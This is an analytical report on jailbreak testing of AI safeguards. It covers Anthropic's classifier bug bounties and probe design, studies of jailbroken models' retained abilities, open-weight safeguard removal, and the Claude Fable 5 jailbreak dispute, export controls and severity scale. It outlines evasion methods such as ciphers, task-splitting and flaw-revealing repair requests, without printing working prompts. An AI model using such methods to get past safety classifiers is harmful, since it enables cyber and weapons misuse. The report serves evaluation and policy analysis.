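Anthropic soon tested a more practical system, a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by letting the public attack it from February 3 to 10, 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, which it updated with the results, 339 people took part in over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

For five days nobody got through all eight questions, but four participants did over the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. Anthropic decided that the other two participants' methods weren't universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 altogether.

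It would be accurate to say either that this system withstood thousands of hours of attacks or that it was broken within a week. The 3,700 hours are the combined time of everyone who took part, most of whom failed, so they don't show how long the winning team needed. A skilled attacker would presumably need far less time.

On the other hand, the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expert knowledge might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers once it knew about a jailbreak.

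A developer that can repair its model's safeguards has a major advantage over Meta, which couldn't fix downloaded copies of Llama 2-Chat. For instance, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier added to Claude Fable 5 blocks one disputed technique in over 99 percent of cases. A repair like this may not stop new techniques.

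### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing exposed a more basic weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An answer whose meaning depends on the prompt can look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 of these in the older design. Four got the model to answer all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

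Anthropic's solution was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This seemed to work, but it cost 50 percent more to run. To save money, the researchers added a cheap first check that screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the more expensive classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

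In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own internal activations:

s(t) = σ(z(t)), where z(t) = w · a(t) + b.

Here a(t) stands for the activations at token t, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The system averages z over neighboring tokens so that one odd word can't block an answer. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

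Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests because each training exchange has only one label, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout that opening. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(z(t)/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. The tokens the probe scores as most harmful count the most, and a harmless opening counts very little. The weighting also heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which is appropriate because even one would interrupt the user.

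When the probe's score is high enough, the system combines it with the larger classifier's score, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is better than either one alone. Only about 5.5 percent of traffic needs this second check.

The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
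|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check added | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports a large and well-supported reduction in the computation its classifiers need. The final version adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The headline figure of a 40-fold reduction is relative to the design that needs the most computation, but the final version still needs almost 30 times less than the older design.

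The improvement in false positives depends more on which baseline is used. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic. But the older design, as rebuilt for the new paper, refused only 0.073 percent, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

It's less clear how much harder the final version is to jailbreak than the others. If attackers had found vulnerabilities in it at the same rate as in the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7. Even if every attempt were independent, they would have found one or none around 12 percent of the time by chance. The difference between one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 is almost no evidence that one version is harder to jailbreak than the other.

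Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. This is good evidence that it is hard to break, but such results depend a lot on who is attacking. Participants in the paid program also failed to find a jailbreak for the previous design that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question. Expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

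*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. But finding those jailbreaks set off many flags, which account monitoring could catch.

### Do jailbroken models keep their abilities?

A jailbreak that gets past strong classifiers may have to be so convoluted that the model gives worse answers. In one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of graduate-level science questions. Two kinds of disguise that attackers had used against the older classifiers reduced its accuracy to 49 and 32.3 percent. If all jailbreaks reduced accuracy this much, even a successful attacker would get unreliable help.

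Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that developers can't count on this. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They measured the loss as

(A − J) / A,

where A is the model's accuracy on plain questions and J is its accuracy on the same questions with a jailbreak applied. For J, they tried ten ways of asking and used the best result, as a determined attacker would.

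When jailbroken, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost only 7.7 percent. Much of the difference came from the 19 of 28 jailbreaks that used ciphers, because the stronger models could decode text that Haiku couldn't. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every test. An attacker would gain more from jailbreaking a newer model than from using an older one that answered freely.

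The losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12 percent on the one that depended most on recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent on a longer agentic task. But the jailbreak OpenAI tried on GPT-5.6 hardly affected the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks, so losses on long tasks aren't always this large.

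The averages also understate the risk, because a capable attacker would choose the best jailbreak. When Zhu and colleagues ran the automated attack from February, it got between 92 and 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier. The attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 percent. Some elaborate ciphers also got past the classifier fairly often, but they reduced the models' performance by about a third.

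Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of how well a model can help with dangerous work. They show the model the right answer among several others, while someone following a long procedure needs every step to be right. Still, the researchers seem right to advise developers not to assume a meaningful loss of ability in their safety arguments, especially since the loss is smaller in better models.

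### Better defenses or smarter models?

The most widely quoted evidence that models are getting harder to jailbreak comes from two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose team broke one model in ten minutes and another in over seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that both tests concerned biological misuse and that the team found a universal jailbreak each time, though it had to develop a new one for the second model.

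This is real progress, and a beginner would probably have needed far longer than the experts. But the comparison covers only two unnamed models, in one of the best-defended domains. The ratio of about 40 also depends heavily on the ten minutes it took to break the first model. If the team had taken 20 minutes, the ratio would have been about 21. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which could suggest that each new generation is 40 times harder to break. According to the institute's own report, progress has been much more limited for some systems and outside biology.

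The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards, which fits what Zhu and colleagues later found.

The institute attributes the gains mostly to the effort and money companies put into their defenses. Davies says his team hadn't seen evidence that the gains come mainly from smarter models understanding better what a user is trying to do, though people had expected this when he started working on jailbreaks.

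The best argument for the institute's view comes from comparisons within a single model. Davies's team found one model much harder to break on biology than on other requests. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, but its developer had concentrated on biology. Similarly, Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the generated attacks without any change to the model they guarded. The biology comparison is imperfect because, as the institute notes, topics with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend.

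Comparisons between models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The R² of 0.097 between capability and robustness comes from a competition held in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to break their instructions, for example by leaking private data. Every model eventually failed at every type of task. Some pairs of models with similar abilities, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, differed substantially in robustness. Giving models more time to think helped little or not at all.

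An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If it covers the 19 models in the organizers' competition-based benchmark, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. They make intelligence a less likely explanation for the gains, but they can't show that classifiers are responsible, because they come from agents breaking their instructions rather than from attacks on classifiers that guard against biological misuse.

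The classifier's own intelligence does seem to matter. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. A smarter main model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its classifier doesn't. A company that improves its main model therefore has to keep improving the classifier too, which is another reason robustness depends on investment.

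None of these tests measured how much each company had spent, so the case that investment matters is partly an inference. Differences in investment would help explain why companies with similarly advanced models can get very different results. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

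### Why classifiers don't protect open-weight models

Classifiers and account monitoring work only while the model is run by its developer or someone else who wants them there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

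A developer can still release a classifier along with the weights. The classifier can prevent accidental misuse, discourage unsophisticated attackers, and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safeguards. A company that hosts the model for customers can also guard it with classifiers. But this makes only that company's service harder to jailbreak, since attackers can download the model and run it themselves.

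This leaves refusal training, which is part of the weights but easy to remove. A small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Further training on harmless data can weaken it too, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may accidentally damage the safeguards. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training, with limited success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for keeping an attacker from restoring a model's removed knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of training. That isn't much of an obstacle for someone who can already retrain the model.

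The most promising defense is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Jailbreaks can't extract information that a model never learned, but an attacker might supply it, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. Researchers also don't know exactly which training data produce which abilities, so they can't be sure what to remove.

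The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The main concern is a smaller group of determined attackers, who may also be able to use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models without their developers noticing.

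Open-weight models also limit how long classifiers on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Even if classifiers stop attackers from using a closed model's dangerous ability, attackers may get the same ability from an open-weight model some months later. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments and defenders can use to prepare.

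## What did the dispute over Claude Fable 5 show about what counts as a break?

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that people can agree on most of what a model did and still disagree about whether anyone broke its safeguards. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got the model to reveal software flaws that it had refused to look for. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker, publicly available models did the same work. The government was mainly concerned that the safeguard had failed, while Anthropic was concerned with how much the failure helped an attacker.

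### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology.

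The safeguards were meant to limit a strong ability to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test on a version of Firefox that had known flaws and lacked some of its usual defenses. Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4 percent of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier public model, did so in 8.8 percent.

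ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's main claim, that a bug bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing." Three days later, Anthropic said testing had totaled thousands of hours, including work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff.

According to the system card, the 1,000 hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts in a public competition, where participants attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, nevertheless later reported that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 itself for 1,000 hours. The participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming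 interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges that both restrictions limit what the results show.

The UK institute had more success. Within a few hours, its team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent, but could not get it to complete long tasks reliably. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because it was also adapting its methods to a new kind of test. It was still testing when Fable 5 launched.

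These results are compatible with Anthropic's claim partly because Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and many of its test tasks required a long series of actions. FAR.AI's definition requires success on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in one domain. The institute's first jailbreak might have met that standard for single questions, but the institute didn't publish the share of questions the jailbreak worked on.

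Still, Fable 5 was harder to misuse than its predecessors. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could send the model up to 400 messages per task and back up whenever it was blocked. The attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so a jailbreak in the first week should not have shocked anyone who had read it.

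### Pliny's claim

Within two days of Claude Fable 5's launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

Both sides could have been right. Someone who got the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, on a subject the classifiers didn't cover, had jailbroken it in the ordinary sense but hadn't tested the safeguards Anthropic based its claim on. Fable 5 also passed many blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an answer in a Fable 5 session might have come from Opus 4.8.

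Anthropic had an advantage in this argument because it could check which classifiers had run and which model had answered. Outsiders could only judge whether the posted answers looked dangerous, and had to rely on Anthropic's account for the rest.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

The Amazon researchers' report had far greater consequences. The best public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. According to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, she later confirmed that the paper was the Amazon report.

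In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the repairs revealed the flaws. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them.

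Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. Both may be describing the same code, because one way to test a repair is to run an attack on the old and new versions and check that it works only on the old one. The experts who rated such demonstrations for CyberDualEval often disagreed about which were risky, so it isn't surprising that Amazon, Anthropic and Moussouris might too.

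The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, recorded the cutoff with a program that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The program stopped getting replies at 9:59 that night.

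*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

### The case for withdrawing the model

Officials and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, held that there must be no known way around a safeguard on a dangerous capability. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and almost any human expert, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. If there was a known way around one of them, it was reasonable to want Anthropic to fix it before offering the model to hundreds of millions of people.

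The report also came from a credible source, since Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. CNAS writes that officials had also received reports of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, and that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access.

The best technical argument for the government's position is that the Amazon researchers' test couldn't show how much an attacker might gain. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and a weaker model might well find those. The test showed that Fable 5 would reveal flaws while repairing code, but not whether the same approach would reveal flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

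Moussouris's defense of the model makes this worry more serious, because she argues that nobody can remove the behavior without making the model worse at repairing software. If she is right, a model that is unusually good at finding hidden flaws will also reveal them when someone asks for a repair, so the safeguard against finding them is weaker than it looks.

However, a rule against known flaws in safeguards would be very hard for any developer to meet. Anthropic argued that applying it across the industry would essentially stop new releases, and the UK institute's record of jailbreaking every system it tested supports this. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had some of these safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards isn't a clear reason for those users to lose access.

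Some people doubted that security was the only motive. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the administration had repeatedly weakened other export controls and been openly hostile to Anthropic. Willison quotes an Axios report in which an anonymous source close to the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might come down to fixing an attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." These accounts give reasons to question the decision, but they don't show that the jailbreak was harmless.

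### The case for leaving it available

Anthropic's main argument was that attackers gained nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. It ran the same tasks on several and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took a useful tool away from people defending software, while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere.

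Anthropic also said it had never promised perfect resistance. It had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring, even though the policy had costs for its business. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent process. It said the government's letter gave no details and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

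Moussouris went further and said the finding wasn't a bypass. In her view, explaining a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She also warned that export controls had harmed defenders before. A 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and she helped renegotiate it.

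Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the paper and knows the field. She told The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she already had strong views about export controls. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter on June 15 asking the government to lift the controls. She said the colleagues who shared her concern hadn't read the paper, so their support is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

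Anthropic's position was less absolute than hers. It accepted that the technique had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets into the margin has bypassed the safeguard but hasn't reached what it was built to protect. Whether that counts as a break depends largely on the definition. It matters more whether the same technique could have gone beyond the margin, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

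### The return and its cost

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that in exchange, Anthropic had promised to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back on July 1 under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a "fragile truce."

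Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If its researchers thought the original safeguards were that strong, the department's leaders must have cared more about the known vulnerability than about overall robustness. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it may leave out reservations.

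Users paid for the repair with more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't put a number on the increase.

Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was a bad tradeoff. Routine coding and debugging make up much of a defender's daily work, and most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. She was right that the repair would have drawbacks. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior looks less accurate, at least for the technique in the report.

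### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

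A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works in a try or two and takes little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
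| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows a lot about hacking. Ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about language models to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes great skill with language models could still produce answers that transform a hacking expert's work.

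In simplified form, the provisional score is

S = G + B + W + D, if G > 0,

where the letters stand for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The total determines a provisional level. People can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if developers have no quick way to fix it. They can't lower it.

If G is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Because the scale adds the scores together, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could otherwise get a high rating for being broad, easy to use and public.

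Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical, someone jailbroke a model that month and got it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model could do. The capability gain would have been large, but breadth would have been zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, and discoverability zero if a trusted researcher kept the technique secret. The total might have been fairly low, but an assessor could have raised the level because the flaw was critical, hard to find and present in so much software.

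Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same output. Unlike in the first case, the output wouldn't help an attacker, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero and the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes, even if the technique is public and anyone can use it.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means the scale measures danger rather than robustness. A jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 because other companies have released better models, even though the safeguard is as easy to get past as before. A product with only CJS-0 jailbreaks might be very hard to jailbreak, or it might be easy to jailbreak but not especially capable.

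### Who decides the baseline?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding had no capability gain, so it would be CJS-0 under this scale, even though the technique was easy to use and newspapers had described it. The rating would depend entirely on the claim that weaker models could do the same work, and that claim came from Anthropic, whose product was offline.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but one that finds it every time is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in 50 tries. Publicly known flaws may also be in a weaker model's training data. A fair comparison would give every model the same code and the same number of attempts, without hints about where the flaws are.

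The test would also need to include hard targets. Anthropic's Firefox test would be a good place to start, because Opus 4.8 scores about 9 percent on it and Mythos 5 scores 88 percent. If Fable 5 scored about 9 percent with the Amazon researchers' technique, that would be strong evidence that attackers gained little. If it scored anywhere near 88 percent, the technique would be dangerous, even if the flaws in the original report were ordinary. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers the flaws in the report.

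A small difference between models can greatly change a jailbreak's rating. If assessors decide that weaker models fully match the output of a broad, easy and public jailbreak, it gets CJS-0. If they decide that it offers even a slight improvement over those models, the scores on the other three axes count in full, and the rating is probably much higher. The rule that nobody can lower a provisional level doesn't help here, because the disagreement comes before a level is set.

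The baseline also rises over time, partly because of developers' own releases. Anthropic's comparison included five of its own older or smaller models. Suppose each new public model is 10 percent better at finding flaws than the last. Jailbreaking any one of them would offer only a small gain over what was already available, so each jailbreak could get a low rating even though, after ten releases, attackers would have a tool about 2.6 times as good as the one they started with.

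CNAS proposed a different arrangement shortly before the controls ended. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variations, test them on models from across the industry and judge how severe they are. CNAS also suggested four axes that differ slightly from Anthropic's. One is depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Depth would have captured the difference between what the UK institute achieved in its first few hours and what it achieved two days later. Anthropic's four axes don't measure that difference directly.

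CNAS would also give less weight to abilities that are already available, so people would still argue about the baseline under its proposal, but the government would make the decision instead of the developer. That would help with the worry that companies will excuse their own failures, but less with Warner's suspicion that the government has a grudge against one of the companies. Testing by an independent body that publishes its comparisons would address both concerns better than either proposal.

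### When the developer grades its own failures

Tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, show why it matters who grades the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published on September 1, describes about 74 hours of red-teaming by the company Trajectory Labs. Its testers tried to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and they reported 11 candidate breaks.

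Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that none of the 11 involved anything its policy forbids. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into parts that looked defensive or educational, which kept the overall aim hidden from the model. Six of the ten produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model, which did the most dangerous part of the work.

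Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, and an attacker wouldn't care much that Fable 5.1 didn't write these exploits by itself. Severity on the scale, however, depends on whether Fable 5.1's contribution was necessary. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without help. That is a prediction, whereas the company ran the comparison for the Amazon report.

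The developer is still in the best position to make a first judgment, because it has the full transcripts and the classifiers' records and can respond quickly. Anthropic also deserves credit for describing the 11 cases in enough detail for readers to disagree with its decision. Under its policy, it could have said only that the testers had found no jailbreaks, which would have been much less informative.

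Anthropic's policy changed between June and September. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did. Anthropic now blocks the search mainly in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to work without the source code. In another test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy also permitted. Most of what the Amazon researchers got in June by working around the safeguards would therefore have been allowed in September.

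Moussouris could reasonably see this change as an admission that the behavior was legitimate all along. A skeptic could reply that a developer can reduce the number of jailbreaks by permitting more behavior, without making the safeguards any stronger. The change did help users, since Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about equally well against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the remaining protections hadn't become weaker.

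Anthropic's headline claim also changed. In June, the company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that offers attackers a large gain. A universal jailbreak that experts took months to find and kept secret might not qualify. The newer claim therefore doesn't necessarily rule out a universal jailbreak, although Trajectory Labs didn't find one for Fable 5.1.

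### The complaint of December 2026

The most recent dispute is about whether Anthropic repaired a jailbreak it had labeled as fixed. iGuRu.gr reports that a researcher and collaborators at SEI CERT found seven ways to jailbreak large language models, and it links to the researcher's own account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The jailbroken models gave recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the seven methods worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved."

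A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher retried Inception, one of the two techniques, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher argues that even a basic list of blocked phrases would have caught them.

The technique may be older than the July disclosure. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak with the same name that used fictional scenarios and affected several companies' products. If it's the same technique, it had been public for about 19 months by December 2026. But people reuse names, so the two may be different.

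The new severity scale doesn't apply here, because it covers only cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic promised a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but that was also part of its response to the cyber dispute. Someone could still use the same reasoning to argue that recipes for Molotov cocktails add almost no capability, because they are easy to find. An expert would need to judge the advice about uranium.

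That reasoning might justify leaving the jailbreak unfixed, but not marking it as resolved. Anthropic may also have fixed the problem in one Claude model and the researcher later tested another, or an update may have undone the fix. Unlike the argument over Fable 5, this one doesn't depend on a baseline. Anthropic or SEI CERT could largely settle it by rerunning the original prompts and publishing which models they tested, when, and how often the prompts worked.

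## Why do tests of the same model disagree?

Tests of the same model disagree mainly because the attackers differ in skill and in what they know about the defenses. The requests, the model's settings and the grading also differ. For example, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak. It estimated that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. But OpenAI had reported in a system card published on July 9 that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours.

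### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The institute (AISI) lists on its blog a report on GPT-5.5's cyber abilities but none on GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the public account comes from OpenAI. That account is believable because OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate how often outsiders jailbroke its model. OpenAI says some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks as an agent, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. They also did not seem to weaken its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

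The tests disagree partly because OpenAI was repairing the system between them. Before launch, OpenAI reproduced the institute's jailbreaks and the findings of four private red-teaming organizations that had started work on June 3, and worked to block them. FAR.AI therefore probably attacked a better-defended system than the institute did. But the institute kept finding jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to earlier ones, and expects further testing to find similar ones.

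The two teams also defined success differently, but that doesn't explain much of the disagreement. FAR.AI sent each attack as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and graded the text that came back. The institute got the model to carry out long tasks, which is usually harder.

The difference between the attackers probably matters most. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and didn't adjust them to the model's responses. The institute's experts could adjust theirs, and OpenAI helped by giving them inside information about why attempts had failed. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could probe the others separately.

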